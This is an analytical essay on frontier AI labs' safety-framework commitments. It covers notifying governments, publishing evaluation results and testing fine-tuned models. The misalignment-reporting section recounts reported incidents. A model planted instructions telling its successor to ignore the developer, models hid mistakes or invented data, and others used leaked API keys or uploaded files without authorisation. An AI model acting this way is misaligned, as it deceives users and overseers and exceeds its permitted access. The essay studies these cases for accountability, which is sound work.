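Between 72 and 101 days passed from the access to the notice, depending on the day in June. A notification clause could only have shortened the last 10 to 40 days, after OpenAI found out about the access. The delay before that was a failure of monitoring.

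If OpenAI had been bound by the promise in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, it would have had to notify the US government when it concluded that the model needed stronger protections, regardless of what any agent had done. The Australian government would have learned of this only if US officials passed it on.

Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, wouldn't have helped either. The closest it comes to a promise to notify governments is a procedure for breaches of the policy itself. If Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it promises to promptly notify its board but says only that it "may" provide public notice.

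Google DeepMind's clause could cover Australian authorities, because it refers to "appropriate government authorities", but the incident doesn't fit its trigger well. Opening files without permission doesn't show that a model has reached a critical level, and an incident involving one portal falls short of a risk to "overall public safety". Even if the agent's behaviour had suggested that the model could evade oversight, version 3.1 now places that ability below the level at which the clause applies. xAI's February 2025 draft probably wouldn't have applied, because by August the access had ended and was no longer an imminent threat.

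OpenAI's own definition of loss of control doesn't settle whether the incident counts. The company's Frontier Governance Framework, already public at the time, defines loss of control as an inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The definition includes a model evading its developer's controls, and conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. It doesn't list breaking into a computer system. The incident would count if the agent had evaded OpenAI's controls or if opening the files amounted to theft, and both are debatable.

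None of these clauses would clearly have required OpenAI to tell Australia sooner. They were mostly written for cases where a laboratory discovers in its own tests that a model could help build a weapon. In the Medicare case, an agent had already done something to an outsider, and the government needed a prompt message about its own portal. Some laws now require companies to report serious incidents, but a framework could also fill the gap with a sentence such as "We will notify the affected government within 72 hours of learning that a model has accessed its systems without permission." Even if OpenAI had learned of the access on the last day of August, that deadline would have fallen on 3 September, a week before the actual notice.

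### Objections to early notification

Under a rule like Anthropic's, a developer sends a notice whenever it can't show that a model is safe, and many of those models will turn out to be harmless. If nine out of ten notices are false alarms, officials may not read the tenth carefully. Google DeepMind's condition that the risk be unmitigated and material avoids this problem, but the warning comes later and leaves officials less time to act.

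False alarms matter less if the notice states how sure the company is. A developer can report that it couldn't rule out a capability and follow up when it knows more. In 2024, Google DeepMind was considering roughly this approach. It would send an alert when a model reached the evaluation threshold and, in some cases, later report its plans and their results. In version 2.2, Anthropic was also willing to put expensive safeguards on models for which it couldn't rule out a dangerous capability. A company that accepts false alarms when applying those safeguards has little reason to object to them when sending a notice, which is far less expensive.

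Leaks are a more serious worry. A notice explaining exactly how a model helped with a pathogen would be valuable to a terrorist, and a government inbox may be less secure than the company's own systems. The notice could also expose trade secrets. These risks are a reason to limit the first message to the model's name, the threshold and the date, and then hand over the test results through a secure channel. Anthropic evidently thought this could work with at least some institutions, because it planned to share its sensitive list of weapons-related capabilities with AI safety institutes.

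The objection that no competent body exists to receive a notice was strong in 2023. It still holds in many countries, but it is weaker in the United States and Britain because they now have AI institutes. It applies mainly to warnings about capabilities, which take expertise to interpret. The people who ran the Medicare portal didn't need to know anything about AI evaluation to check their access logs and fix the vulnerability.

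Perhaps the best argument against a strict promise to notify governments is that it gives developers a reason to run weak tests, which are less likely to find anything they must report. This incentive is strongest when the duty begins only once a test finds a dangerous capability. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy reduced it by requiring notice when the company failed to make a convincing case that the capability was absent, so a developer that skipped the difficult tests would still have had to give notice. However, the company would have judged its own case and could have accepted weak evidence.

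## Promises to publish evaluation results

Promises to publish evaluation results matter mainly because outsiders can usually spot a weak test only by reading how the developer ran it. Published results also reach researchers, customers and officials in countries that no company would think to notify. OpenAI and Anthropic have not removed their publication promises, but both have changed which models the promises cover and when the results are due.

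A publication promise needs to specify which models it covers, what the company will publish about them, when, and what it may leave out. A company that promises only to "publish our evaluation results" could keep that promise by publishing a single test score a year after releasing the model.

Scores alone also mean less as models improve. When Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its policy, it said that its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that a given model's risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. The company had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time such studies finished. Readers who learn only that a model passed a biology test have even less information than Anthropic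 did. To judge the release, they also need the methods and the company's reasons for going ahead.

### OpenAI's scorecard and its replacement

The public part of OpenAI's 2023 beta framework was to be a Scorecard rating risk from low to critical in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. Each category would get one rating before safeguards and another after. OpenAI (2023) planned to update the Scorecard frequently and to run tests before, during and after training, including whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled.

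OpenAI listed the Scorecard as one of three sections of a public "living document", which implies that the public would see it. But the company never promised to publish the results or set a date for doing so. The Scorecard in the beta was a template with made-up ratings. OpenAI promised that its board and, with some redactions, its staff would be able to see reports and decisions. It mentioned system cards only as something it already produced.

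Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced this implied promise with an explicit one. OpenAI promises to release information about its results for "major deployments", covering the scope of testing, the capability evaluations in each tracked category, the reasoning behind the decision to deploy, and any other decisive context. For models beyond the High threshold, it will also describe the safeguards. It may redact or summarise "where necessary", for example to protect intellectual property or safety.

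The clause improves on what OpenAI promised to publish, especially by promising to explain the decision, but it sets no deadline. The frequently updated Scorecard is also gone. OpenAI renamed it the Capabilities Report and now sends it to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI staff. None of the twelve entries in version 2's change log mentions public disclosure.

OpenAI doesn't define "major deployments", and its testing rule clearly covers more than those. The rule applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly cross a capability threshold, unless an existing report on safeguards already addresses the risk. OpenAI's examples include important agents used only by its own staff and older models with significant new features. If OpenAI considered one of these deployments minor, it could find something alarming in testing and still not have to publish the results.

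The clause does not cover a model that OpenAI decides not to release, because there is no deployment to report on. In November 2026, OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had held back when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The public has an interest in knowing what tests of such a model found, particularly if staff keep using it.

Some limit on what OpenAI publishes is reasonable. The company wrote in version 2 that it was releasing models more often than before, and a hundred-page report on every small update would make the important ones harder to find. But OpenAI already compiles a Capabilities Report for every model it tests under the framework, so publishing a page from each would take little extra work.

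Version 2 also contains a publication promise that is easier to enforce. If a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but only if it publicly acknowledges doing so. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's and share information to support that claim. OpenAI would therefore break its framework by lowering the requirements quietly. The clause on evaluation results doesn't make publication a condition of deployment, so OpenAI can deploy first and publish whenever it is ready.

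### Deep Research and GPT-4.1

OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), was more specific about timing than the framework itself. In the announcement, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release", as it had done for GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5.

OpenAI first offered Deep Research, a tool that searches the web at length and writes up what it finds, to subscribers on its most expensive plan on 2 February 2025. It published the system card on 25 February, as it extended access to more users. Customers therefore had the tool for about three weeks before outsiders could read the results of its safety tests. OpenAI published the results "with" the release only if "release" means the wider one.

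The argument over GPT-4.1 was about whether it counted as a "frontier" model. OpenAI released it to software developers on 14 April 2025, one day before version 2, and published no system card. The company said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so wouldn't get a separate card. In May it added that GPT-4.1 did about as well as GPT-4o on OpenAI's standard safety tests and was no more intelligent than o3, the company's leading reasoning model.

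The explanation is reasonable in terms of risk, since a model that adds no dangerous ability probably needs less scrutiny. But o3 came out two days after GPT-4.1, so nobody outside OpenAI could have compared the two when GPT-4.1 was released. The larger problem is that OpenAI didn't publish the test results at launch, and a company needs such results to show that a model isn't at the frontier. A short system card with the scores and the conclusion would have been enough.

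OpenAI released both Deep Research and GPT-4.1 before version 2, and the beta had no publication clause, so neither release broke a publication commitment in the framework. The two cases do show a weakness in version 2's wording, which would have allowed OpenAI to publish the Deep Research card late, and to publish nothing on GPT-4.1 if it judged the deployment not to be major.

In 2026 OpenAI has done more than its framework requires. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers the flagship model, Sol, and two cheaper ones, Terra and Luna. OpenAI treats all three as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, so it would have been hard to dismiss the smaller models as minor. In September it went further, announcing before Astra's release that the model had reached the Critical level. Version 2 of the framework did not require it to publish that finding so early.

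### Anthropic's move to periodic reports

In version 2.0 of its policy, from October 2024, Anthropic promised to publish key information about the evaluation and deployment of its models, without sensitive details. This included summaries of two internal documents when it deployed a model: the Capability Report, on what the model could do, and the Safeguards Report, on the protections around it. Readers therefore knew when to expect the summaries.

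A summary of evaluation results can easily leave out the caveats. Anthropic reported in October 2024 that some of its earlier evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought these gaps were unlikely to have made it underestimate its models by much. It had recorded them in its internal Capability Report, and it disclosed them publicly when it reviewed its first year under the policy.

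When Anthropic later released Claude Opus 4.5, it made a separate promise to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than that one. These reports cover the danger that a model pursues goals of its own. Anthropic was finding it harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and the assessments had become more subjective than it liked. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026.

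Version 3.0 followed two weeks later, with its Risk Reports every three to six months. These cover capabilities and protections, assess the overall level of risk, and discuss any gaps between Anthropic's own measures and those it recommends for the whole industry. Outside experts review the reports in some circumstances. Anthropic aims to keep redactions to a minimum and lists legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy as the possible reasons for them.

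| Promise | Which models | What | When | What the company may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, beta | Models it tests in four risk categories | Risk ratings before and after safeguards | No publication date | Unspecified |
| OpenAI, version 2 | "Major deployments" | Scope of tests, results, reasons for deploying; safeguards for models beyond High | No deadline | Whatever is necessary, for example to protect intellectual property or safety |
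| Anthropic, 2.0 to 2.2 | Models it deploys | Key information, including summaries of internal reports | At deployment | Sensitive details |
| Anthropic, from 3.0 | All deployed models together | Capabilities, threats, safeguards and overall risk | Every three to six months, with updates on individual models in between | Material covered by four stated reasons |

Suppose a hospital starts using a new Claude model on the day it comes out. Under version 2, it could expect a summary of that model's reports straight away. Under version 3.0, it might wait six months for the next full Risk Report, and Anthropic may have replaced the model by then. That report would include Anthropic's overall judgment of the risk and how the safeguards affect it, which the old promise didn't guarantee. The change is an improvement for someone following the company as a whole, but closer to a trade-off for a customer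 interested in one model.

Anthropic has already changed its rules for the updates it publishes between Risk Reports. The changelog for version 3.3 of its safety framework records only that the company "refines our approach to off-cycle updates regarding the risks of individual models", which doesn't show whether the promise became stronger or weaker. Anthropic did publish a marked-up copy of version 3.3 that shows each edit. By version 3.4, the 30-day rule for risky internal models had also narrowed.

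Version 3.0 also requires Anthropic to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals on which it grades its own progress. Anthropic describes these as public goals instead of hard commitments. In April 2026 it announced that it had met two of them. One was to complete an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. The public learned that the report existed but not what was in it.

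### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

Google DeepMind had less to rewrite, because its framework doesn't promise to publish results when it releases a model. Its disclosure clause is about informing governments. The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore concerned promises Google had made elsewhere.

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. It explained the delay by saying that the first release was experimental and that it would publish the card when the model was generally available. Critics also said the card lacked detail. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaching the Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them.

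The accusation that Google broke its promises is hard to prove. Signatories at Seoul promised openness, but with broad exceptions and no deadline. Google's 2023 commitment to the White House supports the accusation better because it called for a report on each significant new model, but it had no deadline either. The fairer complaint is that Google released the model to the public before disclosing its test results, and that calling the release "experimental" made no difference to the people using it. OpenAI had done much the same with Deep Research.

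xAI's August 2025 framework includes benchmark results among the things the company may publish, so it could publish none and still comply. It also reserves the right to redact them to protect public safety, national security or its intellectual property. xAI had released Grok 4 that July and published the model card in August. Meta published a model card for Llama 4 in April 2025 but no full technical report. In both cases the companies had promised little, and it is difficult to accuse them of falling short.

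### OpenAI's reports on unexpected behaviour

The main addition in 2026 concerned what models do unprompted. It followed an embarrassing discovery in early September, when researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a dormant wiki for German software developers. OpenAI's agents had written the posts. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

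OpenAI had known about the wiki incident for weeks, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, which cited Reuters. The company explained that the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already disclosed, The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reported. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework didn't clearly require disclosure either, because its clause covers test results for models that OpenAI deploys, and this incident involved agents' actions on someone else's website.

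On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports. It uses "misalignment" to mean behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. OpenAI conceded that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. The company had often waited until it could combine several cases in one report or put them in the system card for a new model.

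Any OpenAI employee can now flag a case of unexpected model behaviour, and the safety and alignment teams investigate it and decide whether to publish. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. It set no timetable for complex cases, such as those in which it may have to notify a third party. OpenAI can publish before it has found the cause or a fix.

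Two of the six reports are about the summaries a model writes so it can continue a long task later. An unreleased model from the Astra family put instructions unrelated to the task in 27 of these summaries, including one telling its successor to ignore the developer's messages. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, OpenAI saw no obvious reward during training that would explain this. GPT-5.6 Sol used its summaries to hide mistakes. In one, an agent that couldn't find some historical data proposed inventing plausible values and telling the user only if asked.

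The other reports describe models getting round obstacles in ways nobody had authorised. A model looking for earnings figures searched public code for exposed API keys, which work like passwords, and used them. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made them up. Another model already had the answer to a question about the sizes of lakes but needed a source, so it uploaded a file to the internet and tried to cite it. Agents working together on a spreadsheet uploaded it to a public site because a faulty setup stopped them from sharing files locally. In the sixth case, models in training left one another messages in an internal software repository and used what they read to improve their answers.

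The new deadlines would have required OpenAI to report sooner. It found the instructions in the Astra summaries on 9 August and reported them 38 days later. If it had treated the case as a minor investigation and started counting when it found them, the report would have been due on 25 August. The main incident with the API keys took place on 15 May. OpenAI discovered it ten days later and made it public after almost four months.

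The most serious cases, however, have no deadline. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), OpenAI said that the Hugging Face attack would have gone on the track for large investigations. An early report could expose a weakness that the victim hasn't fixed, but OpenAI could still promise to disclose an incident within a few days and add the details later.

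OpenAI also chooses which cases to report, and it warned readers not to treat the six as a sign of how often such behaviour occurs. It did publish rates for one case. Its monitors found instructions to hide mistakes or other misaligned behaviour in 2.15% of the summaries they checked during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra. These rates are more useful than another anecdote because readers can use them to check whether the problem is getting better. If OpenAI published them regularly, its choice of cases would matter less.

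The new promise is weaker than a clause in the Preparedness Framework in one respect, because OpenAI calls it voluntary and keeps it in a separate document. OpenAI's leaders currently decide what needs further investigation, though The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reported that the company wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators. Even so, outsiders had no such promise before, and OpenAI made it at a time when it had good reason to want less attention.

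### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, scores AI developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their flagship models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, even as companies' promises to publish became more detailed. One might expect the average to rise if companies were keeping those promises. IBM came first with 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle.

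Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. The 2025 edition added new questions and covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so the two averages are based on different sets of companies and questions.

Many of the questions also concern things that safety frameworks never promised to reveal. For example, one question in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* asks how the developer acquired its training data. The assessors quoted the system card for o3 and o4-mini, in which OpenAI mentioned public information, data from partners, and material from users and human trainers. They concluded that OpenAI had described some methods but hadn't clearly stated which ones it used. OpenAI may well deserve to lose a point for that, but readers can't tell from the answer whether it published its tests for dangerous capabilities.

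The index covers flagship models, so it would also miss a case like GPT-4.1. It is decent evidence that developers became less open in general while OpenAI's written promise became more explicit, but poor evidence about evaluation results in particular, for which the individual releases are a better guide.

### Security, trade secrets and redaction

Companies have good reasons not to publish everything. A public report can leak dangerous details to far more people than a notice to a government can. Test methods can reveal to competitors how a company trains its models. Published test questions may also end up in the training data of later models, and the test then stops working.

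Redaction deals with most of this, because a developer can withhold the questions and still publish how many it asked, how the model scored, what score would have caused concern, and what it concluded. An attacker gains very little from those facts. OpenAI and Anthropic both already allow themselves redactions, so neither needs to skip a report to protect a secret.

Readers can't tell whether a redaction was necessary or just convenient for the company. Anthropic's list of four reasons for redacting is narrower than OpenAI's "where necessary", though "intellectual property" could cover almost anything in a technical report. It would help if companies marked every cut and gave the reason for it, and it would help more if someone independent could check the cuts against the full text, which is one argument for outside review.

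Confidential sharing with a government or a reviewer is a good way to handle dangerous details, but it can't replace publication, because customers and researchers would still have to trust a judgment they couldn't examine. OpenAI itself argued, when it introduced its misalignment reports, that decisions about AI development should rest on evidence that people outside the companies "can examine for themselves".

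In the disputes of 2025, OpenAI argued that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model, and Google argued that its release of Gemini 2.5 Pro was only experimental. Neither claimed that publishing a card would help attackers, so secrecy doesn't explain these disputes either, and more generous rules on redaction wouldn't have changed either decision. A clearer trigger might have, such as "We will publish our evaluation results on the day anyone outside the company can use the model." That rule would have covered Deep Research, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It would also put pressure on developers to write thin reports or delay releases, so a sensible version might require a short card on the first day and the full report within a month.

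## Promises to test fine-tuned and derivative versions

A published test result covers the version of a model that the developer tested, but many people use a different version, such as one that a customer has fine-tuned or that the developer has distilled to make it cheaper to run. OpenAI made the most demanding promise about such versions in 2023, when it promised to fine-tune its models for dangerous tasks and test the results. In April 2025, it reduced this to an example about models whose weights it releases. Anthropic and Google DeepMind promised to retest after set amounts of progress, but neither company still specifies those amounts.

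### Three promises about fine-tuning

A promise to "test fine-tuned models" can mean three different things, and the dispute over OpenAI's revision is hard to follow without separating them.

A developer that promises worst-case testing commits to fine-tuning the original model for a dangerous task, such as planning a biological attack, and measuring how well it then performs. This testing is a form of elicitation, because its purpose is to learn how capable a determined attacker could make the model at that task. Nobody outside the company uses the fine-tuned version.

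Release testing covers the versions that the developer itself puts on the market. If a company sells a small model distilled from a large one, its customers need to know what the small model can do, and they may not be able to infer that from the large model's score.

Retesting covers models already in use. Even if a model has not changed, an old test score can understate what someone could do with it today, because people get better at fine-tuning and the company may have started letting customers fine-tune a model they could previously only prompt.

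Good worst-case testing makes release testing and retesting less urgent. If testers have pushed a model as far as they can and it is still well short of a threshold, its distilled and fine-tuned versions probably are too, at least until someone finds a better training method. Testers who examine only the model customers would receive learn much less about the versions others might make from it.

### OpenAI's wording in 2023 and 2025

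In the 2023 beta, OpenAI promised to test versions of its models that had no safeguards and were fine-tuned for each "misuse vector", meaning each way of doing harm with a model. It explained that fine-tuning might bring out more of a model's ability in one area and that it wanted to test the worst case it knew of. Before critics read the promise this way in 2025, an early commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, had summarised the plan as fine-tuning for dangerous capabilities and testing at least every time training compute doubled.

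The beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had no separate clause on derivative versions. It allowed OpenAI to deploy only models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards, so on a strict reading every version needed a score, including a distilled one.

In version 2, OpenAI describes its tests as an attempt to approximate everything an attacker could get out of the model. Testers use the most capable settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds, which are programs that let a model use tools and work through a task in steps. OpenAI mentions fine-tuning only in brackets, as an example of how to adapt the tests to the access it expects people to have.

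| Promise | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case testing | OpenAI will test "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector" | Tests "should be tailored" to expected access, "e.g. doing finetuning if the weights will be released" |
| Release testing | No separate clause; every deployed model needs an acceptable score | Covers "incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability" |
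| Retesting | As often as needed to catch non-trivial changes, including after a doubling of effective compute | Covers changes such as "enabling finetuning", if they make the existing reports no longer reasonably applicable |

In the beta version of its framework, OpenAI firmly promised worst-case testing for every model it tested. The current version only gives an example about open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. OpenAI probably still fine-tunes some closed models, because it may have to train a separate version to get one that almost never refuses. But that training makes a model more willing to help with a dangerous task, and in the beta OpenAI also promised training that would make the model better at the task.

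OpenAI's new Preparedness Framework names distilled models and incremental updates in its rule on release testing, where the old one only implied them. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, which is generally harsh about the company, praises the new rule's broad scope.

OpenAI's retesting policy became weaker in one respect and stronger in another. A doubling of effective compute no longer triggers retesting, but OpenAI now recognises that letting customers fine-tune a model, or releasing its weights, can make an earlier result out of date. The beta version of its framework listed neither as a reason to retest.

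### Steven Adler's charge

Within a day of the revision, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported his objection that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. He also wrote that he was happy to see the revision overall, and noted that nothing had strictly required OpenAI to do the work.

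Adler was right about worst-case testing. His word "quietly" is also fair, because OpenAI's changelog presents the new passage as more detail on its approach. But his complaint doesn't hold for release testing. Version 2 of the framework requires OpenAI to test a fine-tuned model before deployment if it has reason to think the model might cross a threshold.

Version 2 says that tests should match the access people will have, and gives open weights as an example, so it is slightly too strong to say that OpenAI kept fine-tuning tests only for open-weight models. Customers who can fine-tune a closed model through OpenAI's own service have that kind of access too, so the principle ought to cover the service. OpenAI didn't write this down, though, and the wording "should be tailored" leaves the decision to the company.

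Adler had written about the old promise earlier, in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*. He called OpenAI's approach "truly laudable" and said no other company had committed to it, but he found little public evidence that OpenAI was following through. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says more bluntly that the company ignored the "fine-tuned" part of its old text. If so, OpenAI cut a promise it hadn't been keeping, and the amount of testing may not have changed. Even then, outsiders could no longer point to a gap between what OpenAI promised and what it reported, as they could before April 2025.

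Goldman and Kahn quote no reply from OpenAI to Adler. The company's reasoning is easier to find in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which it published with two open-weight models in August 2025. There OpenAI restated its longstanding view that tests of an open-weight model should allow for the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify it, including fine-tuning. Someone who downloads the weights can train them on anything, whereas a user of a closed model can do only what the company's service allows, and the company can close the account.

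That is a good argument for testing open-weight models more thoroughly, but it hardly justifies exempting closed ones. Thieves could steal a closed model's weights and fine-tune it freely. The company may also build specialised versions itself. According to a reply to a comment under Adler's post, developers sometimes have such versions in-house and don't seem to test those either.

### Footnote 6

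OpenAI attached a footnote to the line about distilled models in version 2. Under it, a model that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantises from one it has already found to be below a High threshold "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures", unless there is reason to believe that its capability has increased significantly.

This is sensible for quantised and distilled models. Quantisation stores a model's numbers less precisely, which usually makes the model slightly worse, and a distilled model is a small one trained on a large one's outputs, which usually leaves it less capable than the large one. Grouping fine-tuned models with these is harder to justify, because fine-tuning is meant to make a model better at something.

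OpenAI had worked in roughly this way before it wrote the footnote. According to its system card for o1, an earlier reasoning model, the company ran its preparedness tests on a near-final version and applied the results to the versions it released afterwards. It judged that the later training had made only incremental improvements, such as better formatting and instruction following, and few people would want a company to repeat its bioweapons tests because a model's formatting had improved.

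It is hard to know when an exception applies. The best reason to believe that a version has become more capable is a test result, and the footnote may excuse the company from the test. The line the footnote is attached to has the same problem, since OpenAI can hardly discover an "unexpectedly" large increase without measuring it. In practice, the company needs at least a quick check of every version. It has the means, because version 2 of the framework also provides for automated tests, called Scalable Evaluations, alongside slower "deep dives" by experts.

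The footnote also depends on the promise that OpenAI weakened, because it relies on an earlier finding that the parent model was below High. Under the 2023 text, reaching that finding would have included trying to fine-tune the parent for harm, so a later fine-tuned version would have been unlikely to prove unexpectedly dangerous. Under version 2, OpenAI can reach the same finding about a closed model without fine-tuning it for the dangerous task. Either edit alone would be fairly harmless, but together they leave a gap in testing.

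That gap has since narrowed in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. In both areas, OpenAI treats its GPT-5.6 models as High, so the footnote doesn't exempt versions made from them.

### Retesting by compute and by calendar

OpenAI's doubling trigger used effective compute, which combines the computing power that goes into training a model with the efficiency of the training method. A new method that gets the same result from half the computing power counts as a doubling.

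Anthropic promised a full round of tests after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months' worth of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques. The company had set this period at three months in 2023 and lengthened it to six in version 2.0 of its policy, in October 2024. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind said only that it was "aiming" to test after a sixfold rise in effective compute or three months of progress in fine-tuning.

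If effective compute rises a hundredfold, a developer that tests at every doubling has to stop and test six times. A developer that tests at every fourfold rise stops three times, and one that tests at every sixfold rise stops twice.

For derivative versions, however, a calendar trigger is more useful. Fine-tuning usually takes a small fraction of the computing power used to train the original model, so a specialised version could be much better at one dangerous task without approaching a doubling. When OpenAI introduced version 2, it similarly noted that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before. Testing at fixed intervals would eventually catch capabilities that a compute trigger would miss, and it avoids the difficult task of measuring how much fine-tuning methods have improved.

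All three companies have dropped the numbers in their testing commitments. Google DeepMind's version 2.0, from February 2025, states only a general intention to test its most powerful models regularly. This is modestly weaker than the earlier wording, since "aiming" never bound the company to much. OpenAI now decides for each deployment whether to test, and it promises to reassess its tests "as needed" as elicitation techniques improve.

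Anthropic's change is harder to classify. Version 3.0 replaced the retesting rule with Risk Reports every three to six months, an interval that may be shorter than the old one. But Anthropic could meet this schedule by discussing last year's results again, whereas the old rule required it to re-examine the models. The public now gets a regular account of the risks, but no guarantee that it is based on new tests.

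### A model four points short of a threshold

Suppose a developer considers its threshold crossed when a model scores 80 or higher on a biology test. Its new closed model scores 76. Two months after release, the developer fine-tunes the model into an assistant for laboratory scientists, and this version would score 83 if tested.

Under OpenAI's 2023 text, testers should have made something like the laboratory assistant themselves before the original release. If they were about as good at fine-tuning as the people who later made the product, they would have seen a score in the low eighties and rated the original model as High before safeguards. OpenAI then couldn't have deployed it until safeguards brought the risk down to Medium. The company would also have known roughly how dangerous the laboratory assistant could be before it was made.

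Under version 2, the testers would measure the original model with its refusals trained away and with good scaffolding, and get 76. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could then ask for a deep dive or conclude that the model was below High. If it reached that conclusion, footnote 6 would apply to the laboratory assistant, and OpenAI would have to decide whether it had reason to expect a significant increase.

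A seven-point increase wouldn't be significant for most models, but this assistant's parent was only four points below the threshold. The footnote is about the size of the increase, while the danger depends on how close the parent was to the threshold. The main rule in version 2 handles this better because it covers any deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, which clearly includes a biology assistant made from a model four points short. A careful company would therefore test the assistant, but one in a hurry could rely on the footnote to avoid testing it. The advisory group, whose members OpenAI's leaders appoint, settles any ambiguity.

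The outcome depends on who does the fine-tuning. If a pharmaceutical company made the assistant through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, OpenAI should have reconsidered the original test result when it opened the service, but it would have no duty to test each customer's version. If OpenAI planned to release the weights, its testers should have fine-tuned the model first and would probably have found the problem.

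Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy would have dealt with the case earlier, though not through its two retesting triggers, since the assistant took only two months and little computing power to make. That version required Anthropic to show that a model was far enough below a threshold. Anthropic would have struggled to show this for the original model at 76, so that model would have received the stronger protections from the start. Under the current policy, the assistant would appear in the next Risk Report, up to six months later, unless Anthropic published an update on it first.

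The example is plausible. According to METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025), OpenAI's o3 did better than the expert baseline on three of the company's four biology evaluations and fell short only on ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory protocols. OpenAI judged o3 below High. A version of o3 with enough extra training in finding such mistakes would have removed the clearest remaining evidence for that judgment.

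### How much fine-tuning adds: the gpt-oss study

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight models, OpenAI ran the worst-case test that it had described in 2023. It tried to make the model as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

They imagined an attacker with technical skill, good infrastructure, access to specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but unable to build such a model from scratch. They then took the attacker's role, training the model with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system, which rewards a model for good answers. For biology, they trained the model to browse the web and gave it specialist material, including practice in finding errors in laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on "capture the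 flag" puzzles, in which a player breaks into a practice system, and held back the professional-level puzzles for the final test.

The fine-tuned model improved substantially on many of the biology tests, partly because it answered questions that the released model would have refused. It still fell short of the expert baseline in debugging protocols, even though the researchers had added training for that skill.

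The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical knowledge that biologists rarely write down, and lower on the other internal biology tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped to run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well on these as o3, and about three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model, with browsing. The fine-tuned model was also behind o3 in cybersecurity. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that it had not reached High in either area.

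The researchers also tried to improve the model's answers without further training, by having several copies answer each question and taking the most common answer, but this didn't help. Another comparison suggests that an attacker wouldn't gain much quickly from training the model on more biology texts. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology material in the model's original training data, and the model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which was trained on the full amount.

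The comparison with other open-weight models probably overstates how much gpt-oss would add to the danger, since Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only their own model and a determined attacker could also improve DeepSeek's. Wallace and colleagues also left out AI self-improvement, the third area that OpenAI tracks, reasoning that the model was nowhere near High and that fine-tuning was unlikely to change that.

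Outside reviewers examined the method before the release. According to the model card, they made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers considered most urgent. One recommendation, from METR, led OpenAI to include the protocol-debugging material. METR had asked for training data closer to ProtocolQA because it was the only test that still separated OpenAI's models from the experts.

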